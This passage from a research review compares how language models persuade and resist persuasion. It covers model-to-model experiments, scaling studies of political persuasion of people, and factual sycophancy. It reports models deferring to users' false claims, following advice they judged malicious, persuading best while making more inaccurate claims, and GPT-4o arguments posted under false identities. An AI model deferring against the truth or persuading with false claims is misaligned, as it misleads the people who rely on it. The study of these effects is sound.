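| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 75% |
| GPT-5-nano | 70% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72% | 78% |

GPT-5.1 fits the argument from capability well. It was the strongest persuader and one of the hardest models to persuade, as it was in Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment with factual questions. Even the 17% may overstate how easily it was persuaded, because its rulings varied a little when it was given no argument. The arguments it resisted were its own, which complicates the result, but Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted them about as well.

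A capable model can evidently yield to arguments it has the means to resist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its rulings in a new conversation and 55% when it could see its earlier ruling. The model and the arguments were the same in both conditions, so a lack of legal knowledge or reasoning ability can't explain the difference. Suttle and Lillis attribute it to sycophancy, because a model that sees its earlier ruling may treat the argument as a user's objection and defer to it.

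Extra reasoning had little effect on these listeners. Those that reasoned more yielded less in only 19 of 30 comparisons. Qwen3-32B yielded more often with thinking on, both in new conversations and when its earlier ruling was visible. The difference from Zhao and colleagues' results may come partly from the prompts. Suttle and Lillis told every judge in their main prompt to think step by step, so even models with thinking off could reason before answering.

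Sakhawat and Sadab (2026), in *AREG*, tested eight models in a game where one model, playing a friendly salesperson or fundraiser, had up to ten turns to get money from another, which had just won $100 in a lottery. Each model played every other model five times in each role. GPT-5.2 was the hardest to persuade, losing 4% of its money on average. Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen3 Next were the easiest, losing 37% and 34%. They were also the worst persuaders, each taking about 11% of their opponents' money.

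Among the stronger models, the best persuaders were not the best at resisting. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked first at persuading and fifth at resisting, and the reverse was true of GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's lead came from models that resisted poorly. It took 65% of Mixtral's money and 56% of Qwen3 Next's, about twice as much as GPT-5.2 took from each. Against Grok 4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, which resisted better, GPT-5.2 took an average of 18% and DeepSeek 13%. With only five games per pairing, that smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

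Sakhawat and Sadab found no significant effect of scale on persuading or resisting persuasion, but they measured scale by price and by how much text a model can take in at once, which are poor indicators of capability. Across all eight models, their ratings for the two abilities are positively correlated (0.63), as the argument from capability predicts. That result depends on Mixtral and Qwen3 Next, which were poor at both, and without them the correlation is about −0.39. Neither figure is reliable with so few models.

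## The view that persuading and resisting are separate traits

A third view treats persuading and resisting persuasion as separate traits, so a model's performance in one role poorly predicts its performance in the other. The flexibility hypothesis predicts a positive correlation between persuasive skill and persuadability, and the argument from capability predicts a negative one. If the traits are separate, the correlation should be close to zero. Studies that favour this view often add that the outcome of an exchange depends mainly on the listener, the task and which models are paired.

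The effect of a persuader P on a listener L can be split into four parts:

effect(P, L) = average + skill(P) + persuadability(L) + pairing(P, L)

The average is taken over all pairings. Skill is how far persuader P's results lie above or below that average, and persuadability is how far the results against listener L lie above or below it. The pairing term is whatever remains, for example when a persuader does unusually well against one listener. If the traits are separate, skill and persuadability are uncorrelated across models. Large differences between listeners would not show that the traits are separate, because listeners could differ far more than persuaders even if the best persuaders were always the hardest to persuade.

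### A single exchange between models that disagree

Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, tested seven open models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI on three tasks: deciding whether a remark was sarcastic, answering a yes-or-no commonsense question, and deciding whether a statement was positive or negative in tone. Two models first answered each item separately, each with a short explanation. Where they disagreed, one model (the listener) saw its own answer and explanation alongside those of the other (the persuader), then answered again. The researchers ran each step ten times per item because a model's answers may vary between runs.

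The *influence score* is the rise in the probability that the listener gives the persuader's answer. Suppose a listener calls a remark literal in all ten runs on its own, but sarcastic in seven of ten after reading a persuader's explanation. Its score on that item is 0.7. If the probability falls, the change counts towards a separate *backfire score*, so rises and falls don't cancel each other out. A listener that chose "sarcastic" in three of ten runs on its own, but in only one of ten after a persuader argued for it, adds −0.2 to the backfire score.

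The persuaders in this experiment were not told to persuade. They wrote their explanations before anyone had disagreed with them, and some were very short. Llama-70b's averaged seven words on the sarcasm task. The study therefore measures how much weight listeners give to another model's ordinary explanation, and a skilled persuader had little opportunity to do better than the others.

### Listeners differ more than persuaders

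Laustsen and colleagues paired the four largest models in every combination. The table shows how far the other three models moved each listener on average. The figures in brackets show how far each listener moved when paired with a copy of itself.

| Listener | Sarcasm | Commonsense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-27b | 0.86 (0.97) | 0.78 (0.76) | 0.87 (0.96) |
| Llama-70b | 0.58 (0.51) | 0.69 (0.54) | 0.71 (0.56) |
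| Qwen-72b | 0.39 (0.43) | 0.42 (0.45) | 0.46 (0.54) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.14 (0.67) | 0.42 (0.57) | 0.65 (0.79) |

The standard deviation across models and tasks was 0.19 for persuadability and 0.10 for persuasive skill, so the variance of persuadability was about 3.6 times that of skill. Roy's persuaders also differed far less than the listeners. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) reported the same pattern for moral dilemmas, with susceptibility "far more variable" than the ability to persuade. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B changed their decisions in almost half of the ambiguous dilemmas, while other models mostly kept theirs. Persuasion had little effect when the dilemmas had a clear answer.

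The best evidence for separate traits is the contrast between Gemma-27b and gpt-oss-20b. Both were strong persuaders, but Gemma was also the most persuadable model on every task, with averages of 0.78 to 0.89 when its copy is included. On sarcasm, gpt-oss moved its listeners by 0.53 to 0.89 but moved only 0.28 itself, the least of the four models. Of the two models, the flexibility hypothesis fits only Gemma, and the argument from capability fits only gpt-oss.

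How much gpt-oss resisted persuasion depended on the task. Other models moved it by 0.14 on sarcasm and 0.65 on sentiment, where it was more persuadable than Qwen-72b. Laustsen and colleagues write that harder tasks produced larger shifts, but the average shift in the table was 0.49 on sarcasm, the hardest task, and 0.67 on sentiment, the easiest.

How far Qwen-72b moved also depended on which model was persuading it. On sarcasm, Llama-70b moved it by only 0.13, while Gemma and gpt-oss moved it by about 0.52 on average. Some of Qwen's apparent resistance was backfire. It had the strongest backfire scores of the four models on all three tasks, reaching −0.58 against Llama on sarcasm. Much of its resistance to Llama also disappeared when its first answer was hidden from it. Backfire was otherwise fairly rare, with an average probability of 15% on sarcasm, 12% on commonsense questions and 7%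 on sentiment.

Laustsen and colleagues also found that, within a pair, the stronger persuader tends to yield less. For example, Qwen moved Llama more than Llama moved Qwen on all three tasks. This partly supports the argument from capability, but less than it appears to. When only two models argue, each persuades only as much as the other yields, so the one that persuades more must also yield less. The pattern would appear even if all models were equally persuasive and differed only in how easily they were persuaded. It is more informative that the same model came out ahead on every task, since this would rarely happen by chance.

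### Certainty and size are poor guides

In this experiment, listeners that gave more consistent answers were easier to persuade, though one might expect the opposite. The rank correlation was 0.61 (p = 0.036), but it is based on twelve results from four models, and Gemma strongly influences it. Without Gemma, a recalculation from the published averages gives about 0.40, which is too low to rule out chance with nine results.

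Consistency can also come from a default answer rather than knowledge. Gemma gave the same answer in all ten runs for about 98% of the sarcasm items, but for 92% of the items that answer was the same label, although the two labels were about equally common in the data. It was repeating a default, which it may abandon easily when another model offers a reason. This barely weakens the argument from capability, which holds that knowing the right answer protects a listener, because a model can be consistent without knowing the right answer.

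Yielding often helped on the sarcasm task, where the listeners' accuracy mostly improved after the exchange, but accuracy generally fell on the sentiment task. The influence score therefore mixes warranted and unwarranted changes.

One experiment tested the effect of parameter count by pairing small and large models from the same family. The larger models looked more persuasive overall, but this came mostly from pairings of a model with its own copy. Two copies can disagree only on items where the model wavers between answers, so these pairings cover an unusual set of items. The advantage of size disappeared between different models. The small Gemma and Llama models were at least as influential as the large ones, although the small Qwen did poorly against the large one. Smaller persuaders did cause stronger backfire, perhaps because listeners treated a weak explanation as evidence for their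 own answer.

*Among Them* (2025) found no advantage for larger models in a game of deception based on the video game *Among Us*. Eight models of different types and sizes played, and those that wrote longer messages tended to win fewer games. Winning takes more than persuasion, so the results are weaker evidence of persuasive skill than a direct test would be.

### Persuaders keep their ranking while listeners change theirs

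Bozdag and colleagues gave their persuaders an explicit goal and more room to argue. The claims included 961 matters of opinion, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and 817 wrong answers to factual questions. The persuader sent one argument in the short version, but in the long version it could send up to four and respond to the listener's objections. They scored each conversation by normalised change in agreement, which is how far the listener moved as a share of how far it could have moved.

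The ranking of the persuaders hardly changed between settings. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were the most persuasive of the five main models, about 30% ahead of Claude 3 Haiku, the least persuasive. Making more arguments raised every persuader's score, although for most of them the first two had the largest effect.

The ranking of the listeners changed a good deal with the number of arguments and the type of claim. After a single argument about an opinion, Llama-3.3-70B was the most persuadable and GPT-4o was among the most resistant. With up to four arguments, Claude 3 Haiku became the most persuadable, and GPT-4o was more persuadable than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. On false claims, both GPT models were more than 50% more resistant than any of the others. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were about equally persuasive but differed greatly in how easily they were persuaded, much like gpt-oss and Gemma.

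This is good evidence that a model's persuadability varies with how it is tested. A developer who tested GPT-4o only on false claims would think it much harder to persuade than one who tested it in long discussions of opinion, though the two might still agree on how well it persuades others.

A further test with newer models gives some support to the argument from capability. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, was both the most persuasive and the least persuadable, on opinions as well as false claims. The traits could still be separate, because some models should do well in both roles by chance. But o4-mini was among the more recent models in the study, and if other strong models show the same pattern, the two abilities will start to look connected.

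The scores depend on listeners reporting their own views, so Bozdag and colleagues had 12 graduate students read 125 conversations and judge whether the listener agreed, disagreed or was neutral. The students' judgements matched the listener's own report in 76% of cases. Chance alone would have produced a match in about 35%, which gives a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.63. On the five-point scale, the students' ratings differed from the models' by about half a point on average. That is accurate enough to detect the contrast between GPT-4o and Llama on false claims, but small gaps between listeners could reflect differences in how they report their views.

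Listeners' average agreement with false claims also fell when they gave their final decision, whichever model had been persuading them. When Claude 3 Haiku was the persuader, their agreement with opinions fell too. Bozdag and colleagues think stronger listeners had won over weaker persuaders, so the two agreed on something other than the original claim.

In long conversations, a model's low score as a persuader partly measures how easily it was itself persuaded. This may produce a negative correlation between persuasiveness and susceptibility scores even if the underlying abilities are unrelated. Claude 3 Haiku may be an example, since it was both the weakest persuader and the most persuadable model in long discussions of opinion.

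### Solving puzzles, persuading and staying vigilant

There is good reason to expect some connection between persuading and resisting, because a persuader and a vigilant listener both have to work out what the other believes and wants. Robinson and colleagues therefore thought that success in one might go with success in the other, though they knew of no study that had documented this.

The first test used *Sokoban*, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto goal squares. The player can't pull a box back, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. One model played while another advised it, either to help it or to make it fail. The adviser received a solution from a planning program so that its advice would not depend on its own skill at the puzzle. Five models took both roles: GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1.

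An adviser's persuasive skill was the share of games in which it changed the outcome to match its goal, excluding games that would have ended that way without advice. For vigilance, a player gained a point when it solved a puzzle despite bad advice or because of good advice, and lost a point when it failed because of bad advice or despite good advice. Robinson and colleagues divided the total by the number of games in which they could tell whether the advice had mattered.

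One study concluded that puzzle-solving, persuasive skill and vigilance are "dissociable", meaning that a model can have one without the others. Models that were good at the puzzles did not always notice when an adviser was misleading them, even after a warning that it might. The models wrote more reasoning after bad advice than after good advice, but they could still follow the bad advice and fail.

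The vigilance score makes the comparison with puzzle-solving harder to interpret. GPT-5 solved every puzzle without help, so good advice could not improve its results, and its score came almost entirely from games with bad advice. Claude Sonnet 4 solved only 28% without help, so most of its scored games tested whether it could use good advice. The score therefore mainly measures resistance to bad advice for GPT-5 and use of good advice for Claude, which may partly explain a weak relation with puzzle-solving.

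In a later version of the study, Robinson and colleagues suggest a possible reason why the abilities are separate. They tested six newer models on online shopping, web navigation and merging computer code. The models rated where suggested actions would lead on a scale from −1 to 1, with averages of −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The models could generally identify bad advice, but they often followed it anyway. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to naive trust in the adviser, and a warning in the prompt improved average performance under malicious advice.

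This weakens one step in the argument from capability. A lawyer who can write a strong brief may be able to find the flaw in an opponent's, but only if they look for it. If models have the knowledge to resist but don't apply it, making them more capable could improve their arguments without making them harder to persuade.

### When the best persuader depends on the listener

In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested every pairing of four models, with one trying to persuade the other of an altered fact, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris rather than Munich. GPT-4o was by far the hardest to persuade. Falcon-3-7B did best against listeners that yielded easily, including another copy of itself, while Qwen2.5-7B did better against the more resistant GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Ju and colleagues name Falcon as the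 strongest persuader in one passage but credit Qwen with the highest average success in another, so the study does not settle which was better overall.

The most effective tactic also varied by model. Telling the persuader to stress scarcity raised the success rate by 15% when Llama played both roles, while a fluent, easy-to-follow argument worked especially well when GPT-4o played both. Each model was arguing with a copy of itself in this part of the study, so it's unclear whether a tactic suited the persuader or the listener. Many of the changes in listeners' answers were also fragile. When Ju and colleagues reworded the question, listeners were less likely to repeat the false answer they had just accepted.

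### How much a handful of models can establish

Sakhawat and Sadab, like Robinson and colleagues, conclude that persuading and resisting are dissociated. In their game about lottery winnings, eight models' rankings as persuaders and as resisters had a correlation of 0.33 (p = 0.42), while the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.63. But with eight models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.33 runs from about −0.5 to 0.84, so the result is compatible with no relation and also with a strong tendency for good persuaders to be good resisters.

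Smaller samples are even less informative. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and only a perfect match or a perfect reversal between the persuasion and resistance rankings would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect match or reversal would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and a study of that size can't find a significant rank correlation however closely the two abilities are related.

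These studies establish that a model's persuasiveness does not determine how well it resists persuasion. Gemma-27b is persuasive but not resistant, while gpt-oss-20b is persuasive and not easy to persuade. The two abilities could still be correlated, just as taller people tend to weigh more even though many are lighter than someone shorter. Testing for a correlation would take dozens of models, preferably from many developers, and a single set of tasks.

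The models tested so far are also a narrow group. Laustsen and colleagues published in October 2026, but they tested models from 2024 and 2025 with at most 72 billion parameters, using compressed versions that may behave differently from the originals. Bozdag and colleagues' main results come from models released in 2024. The recent models that have done well in both roles, such as o4-mini and GPT-5.1, are mostly missing from the studies that support separate traits.

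Most of the exchanges were also short. Laustsen and colleagues allowed only one, and the ranking of listeners in Bozdag and colleagues' study changed between one argument and four. An agent that works with other models for hours will hear far more than four arguments, and its resistance to the first may be a poor guide to how it responds to the rest.

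## Does scale make models more persuasive to people?

The flexibility hypothesis and the argument from capability both assume that models become more persuasive as they grow. Experiments with model listeners are a poor test of this because their persuaders differed so little. Experiments with people can be much larger, and when thousands of participants each hear from one randomly chosen model, researchers can detect differences of a point or two on a 100-point scale.

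### Early comparisons of generations and sizes

In 2024, Anthropic compared five of its Claude models from three generations. The models wrote arguments of about 250 words on topics such as the regulation of emotional AI companions, and three people rated their agreement with each argument's claim before and after reading it. Among both the small models and the large ones, each new generation changed opinions more than the last. Claude 3 Opus, the most persuasive, did about as well as human writers competing for a bonus. A comparison across generations can't show how much size contributed to the trend. Anthropic also tried replacing the human raters with models, but the models' scores correlated poorly with people's.

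Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, did more to isolate the effect of model size. They took 22 open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters and trained them all on the same 10,000 instruction-following examples. They also included two leading models of the time, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Each model wrote messages of about 200 words on ten US policy questions. The 25,982 American participants each read one message or none. The study measured persuasion as the difference in support for the policy between those who read a message and those who didn't.

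Persuasiveness rose with the natural logarithm of the parameter count. For a model that grows from N1 to N2 parameters, the estimated gain in percentage points is:

1.26 × ln(N2 / N1)

Making a model ten times larger adds about 2.9 points, whatever its starting size, since ln(10) is about 2.3. A 1-billion-parameter model needs 9 billion more parameters for that gain, while a 10-billion-parameter model needs 90 billion more. Adding only 9 billion to the larger model would gain about 0.8 points.

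The largest models were even less persuasive than this formula predicts. Hackenburg and colleagues conservatively assumed that Claude 3 Opus had 300 billion parameters. At that size, it should have beaten a 7-billion-parameter model by about 4.7 points, but it was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B.

### Why coherent writing accounted for the effect of size

Hackenburg and colleagues tested which message features could explain why larger models did better. Only *task completion* reliably predicted persuasiveness, while length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not. Task completion gave a message one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect. After adjustment for task completion, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant.

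If a competent message moves readers by 8 points and a garbled one doesn't move them at all, a small model that writes competent messages half the time will average 4 points. A larger model that always writes competent messages will average 8, even if they are no more persuasive than the small model's competent ones. Once every message is competent, further growth can't raise the average this way, and GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores.

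This explanation is plausible but unproven, because something else that improves with model size could account for both the better writing and the greater persuasiveness. A 200-word message also leaves little room for the additional information a larger model could provide.

Basic competence could also make persuasive skill and persuadability rise together among very small models. Roy's smallest model may have been hard to persuade because it couldn't follow the arguments. A model that reads badly probably also writes badly, so it would score low in both roles, and both scores would rise with fluency. We could infer little from that about larger models, which are all fluent.

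### Conversation, training and prompts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, studied conversations rather than single messages. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated a policy position from 0 to 100, and most then discussed it for up to ten turns with a model that tried to persuade them to support it. The effect is the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

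This time the measure of scale was *effective compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into a model's initial training. It depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so the results aren't directly comparable with the 2024 formula. The table shows how much each change added to persuasion:

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | 1.6 |
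| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies, developers' finished models | 0.6 |
| Prompt to give facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.9 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.6 |

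The effect of compute was clearest among the open models that Hackenburg and colleagues had trained for conversation in the same way. Among these, persuasion rose by 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Among models that developers had post-trained with their own methods, the rise was 0.3 points and not clearly different from zero. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), although both of those models are probably much larger.

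That version also beat the one from August 2024 by 3.5 points. The two are probably the same size and differ in their *post-training*, the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.6 points, gaining 3.5 points from scale alone would take about 160 times as much compute. OpenAI's methods are not public, so it's unclear what made the newer version more persuasive.

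A separate reward model predicted how far each of at least 12 possible replies would move the listener, then picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made an 8-billion-parameter Llama about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

The small effect of personalisation counts against the flexibility hypothesis, which holds that persuasion depends on adapting to the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial view and reasons, and in some conditions also their age, education and politics. None of the personalisation methods added more than a point. Prompting the model to draw out the participant's views before arguing, or to appeal to their moral values, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Models can still adapt during a conversation without special instructions, which may partly explain why conversations worked better than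 single messages.

### The volume of information and its cost in accuracy

The most effective prompt was an instruction to provide facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, which they call *information density*, and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and 75% among the developers' finished models.

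When models made more claims, the claims were often less accurate. When prompted to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Its new post-training also lowered accuracy by 12.5 points compared with the older version. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, almost twice the average.

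The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that models persuaded best when free to make things up, but Anthropic's prompt may have worked by letting models cite more statistics and sources, real or not.

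False information helps a model persuade more when few true facts support its position. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise or lower belief in a theory, but telling them to use only accurate information made them much less able to raise it. On an ordinary policy question, by contrast, a model can usually find true facts for either side.

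In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford (2025) considers it good news that models persuade with evidence, and expects people to lose trust in models that mislead them. That may happen over time, but people seem poor at noticing false claims within a single conversation. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought it had lied.

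### AI against debaters and fundraisers

That experiment was one of four in which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with human persuaders, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4o, all with a prompt to provide information. In the first three experiments, participants discussed British policy questions by text, without being told whether their partner was human. The table shows how far each group of people moved its listeners, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI moved them:

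| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy questions themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness did not rise significantly, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

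The AI lost its lead when it had to write at human speed and length. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues made it wait about 92 seconds before replying and write about as much as the debaters did. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better or worse than the coached debaters. It took more turns than they did, an average of 6.4 to their 4.7, so it was not more persuasive per turn.

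This suggests that the AI's lead came from how much it could say in the time available. The limits changed both speed and length, so the test can't separate their effects. But the number of claims seems to matter more than length alone, since it predicted persuasion in people better than the number of words did. Each claim may add a little, more claims may raise the chance that one appeals to the listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. By contrast, even meaningless padding swayed the model listeners in Zhao and colleagues' study.

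The rules of the experiment may have widened the gap. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while their partner was replying. In a real text campaign, a canvasser with a file of ready-made answers might come closer to the AI's speed.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, points out that these results may not carry over to larger donations.

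A model that is good at changing people's opinions may not be good at getting them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at moving people to political action. Information density may explain changes of opinion better than changes in behaviour.

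These effects mostly faded over the following months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Why a review of earlier studies found no difference

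*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between models and people. The models' average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Results varied between studies much more than chance would explain.

The meta-analysis covered research found by May 2025. Seven of its 12 results came from single messages, and five of the 12 came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The two findings are compatible because the 2026 experiments used newer models, which held conversations and were prompted to provide information.

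It's harder to tell which of those changes mattered most. When model, format and topic were analyzed together in the meta-analysis, single messages came out much less persuasive than conversations. But that analysis estimated five effects from only 12 results, and in it the GPT-3 models also came out more persuasive than the GPT-4 ones. The direct comparisons in the 2025 experiments are better evidence that conversation helps.

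### From the laboratory to everyday use

Participants in these experiments were paid to have a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people spent eight weeks using either an ordinary chatbot or one that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up. The quiet arguments moved views by 0.034 standard deviations. Some users of the ordinary chatbot then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points.

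Kalla's results suggest that laboratory effects are real but hard to produce when people choose what to talk about. The two methods differed in the number of arguments, and quiet persuasion also has to avoid looking like an argument, so the study doesn't show which difference mattered more.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the November 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost heavily. Polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of what Tadepalli would expect if the advertisements had worked. This is weak evidence, because we can't know how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Most advertisements are also one-way messages, which the experiments found less persuasive than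 conversation.

Low response rates are a clearer obstacle. In one campaign that Tadepalli cites, only 1.7% of the voters contacted replied to the AI chatbot. If all of them had moved by 12.9 points, as people did in the laboratory, the average across all the voters contacted would have moved by only 0.2 points. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is cheaper but not by enough to transform campaigning.

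Linch gives more weight to the limited effects outside the laboratory than to the experiments, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability between a typical person's and a typical professional's. That estimate covers much more than text conversations, including relationship-building and mass persuasion. Linch also describes a case where AI did better in the field than in a controlled test. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted GPT-4o's arguments on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds, and their accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users. OpenAI's test on similar material had put the model at about the 78th. The Zurich accounts used false identities, which laboratory studies seldom allow, and their readers had sought out opposing arguments.

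### How much of the rise comes from size

Much of the clearest gain from adding parameters comes among the smallest models, as they become able to write coherently and stay on topic. Beyond that, persuasiveness seems to rise slowly with size. GPT-4.5 probably took about 280 times as much compute as Llama-3.1-8B, and the 2025 trend implies that this increase would add about 3.9 points. Holding a conversation instead of sending one message adds about as much, and so did OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o.

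These gains can't simply be added together, because several of them come partly from the model making more claims. A larger model may know more facts, post-training may encourage it to use them, and a conversation gives it room to do so. All of these gains are limited by how much a person can pay attention to. Tomaino (2026) also reports, in *From People to Prompts*, that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI, which could make a model more persuasive without any change in its skill.

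This partly supports the argument from capability. Greater knowledge probably gives a model more material for its arguments, but the AI's advantage over the best human persuaders disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. Post-training can also raise persuasive skill without making a model larger, so two models of the same size may differ in skill as much as two of very different sizes.

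## Does scale make models give way more to users?

Early studies found that larger models agreed with users more often. Most newer studies find that larger or more recent models give way less, but they mostly test questions of fact, whereas the early studies mostly tested questions of opinion. There is less evidence on how scale affects praise, such as endorsing a user's bad plan.

### When larger models agreed more

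Perez and colleagues (2022) found that sycophancy increased with size in Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, repeated the tests on Google's PaLM models. Each prompt gave a user's view and then asked a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or language research. The questions had no right answer, and without the user's view, the models did not favor the options that would have matched it.

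Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from PaLM's 8-billion-parameter version to its 62-billion-parameter version, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. *Instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow instructions, raised it by 26.0% in the smallest version.

Larger models may agree with users more partly because they comprehend better. To agree with a user, a model has to work out which option fits the user's view, and Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at this. A model that can't do it will match the user only by chance, however deferential it is.

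They also asked instruction-tuned PaLM models about 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. With no opinion in the prompt, all but the smallest model rejected nearly every one. When the user claimed to agree with the sum, all the models tended to switch and agree too. Comprehension can't explain this result, which is a problem for the argument from capability, because most of the models had the knowledge to resist and didn't use it.

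It is unclear whether larger models still agree more with users' opinions. Wei and colleagues found little sycophancy in preliminary tests of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, perhaps because of extra training or hidden instructions. But in 2026, Nogueira and colleagues found widespread mirroring of users.

### Truth margin and manipulation sensitivity

On factual questions, a model might keep a right answer because it strongly preferred that answer to begin with, or because pressure has little effect on it. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured these separately. They gave models a question with one true and one false answer and recorded the probability of each. The *truth margin* is the model's preference for the true answer before any pressure:

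truth margin = ln P(true) − ln P(false)

A positive margin means the model favours the truth. *Manipulation sensitivity* is how far pressure shifts this margin towards the false answer. The model changes its answer when the shift is larger than the margin.

Here are three invented models under the same pressure:

| Model | P(true) before | Truth margin | Shift | Margin after | P(true) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
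| A | 80% | 1.39 | −2.00 | −0.61 | 35% |
| B | 95% | 2.94 | −2.00 | 0.94 | 72% |
| C | 80% | 1.39 | −1.00 | 0.39 | 60% |

Only A gives way. B is just as sensitive as A but starts with a larger margin, and C starts with the same margin as A but is less sensitive. An experimenter who recorded only whether each model changed its answer would find no difference between B and C. Stronger pressure could reveal the difference. With twice the shift, both would give way, but B's margin would fall to −1.06 and C's only to −0.61.

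De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They kept only questions on which a model favoured the true answer and had produced it at least once in 20 free attempts. They then added 13 kinds of text to the prompt. Eight endorsed the false answer, and the other five were controls that endorsed nothing but mentioned, for instance, that the user was a professor or a child.

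The controls changed fewer than 1% of answers. An expert's endorsement of the false answer changed 55% of answers, a random person's 46% and a majority's 21%. The user's own endorsement changed 17% when the user was very unsure and 47% when the user was very sure. Offering a reward for the false answer changed 33%.

### Why instruction tuning helps large models more

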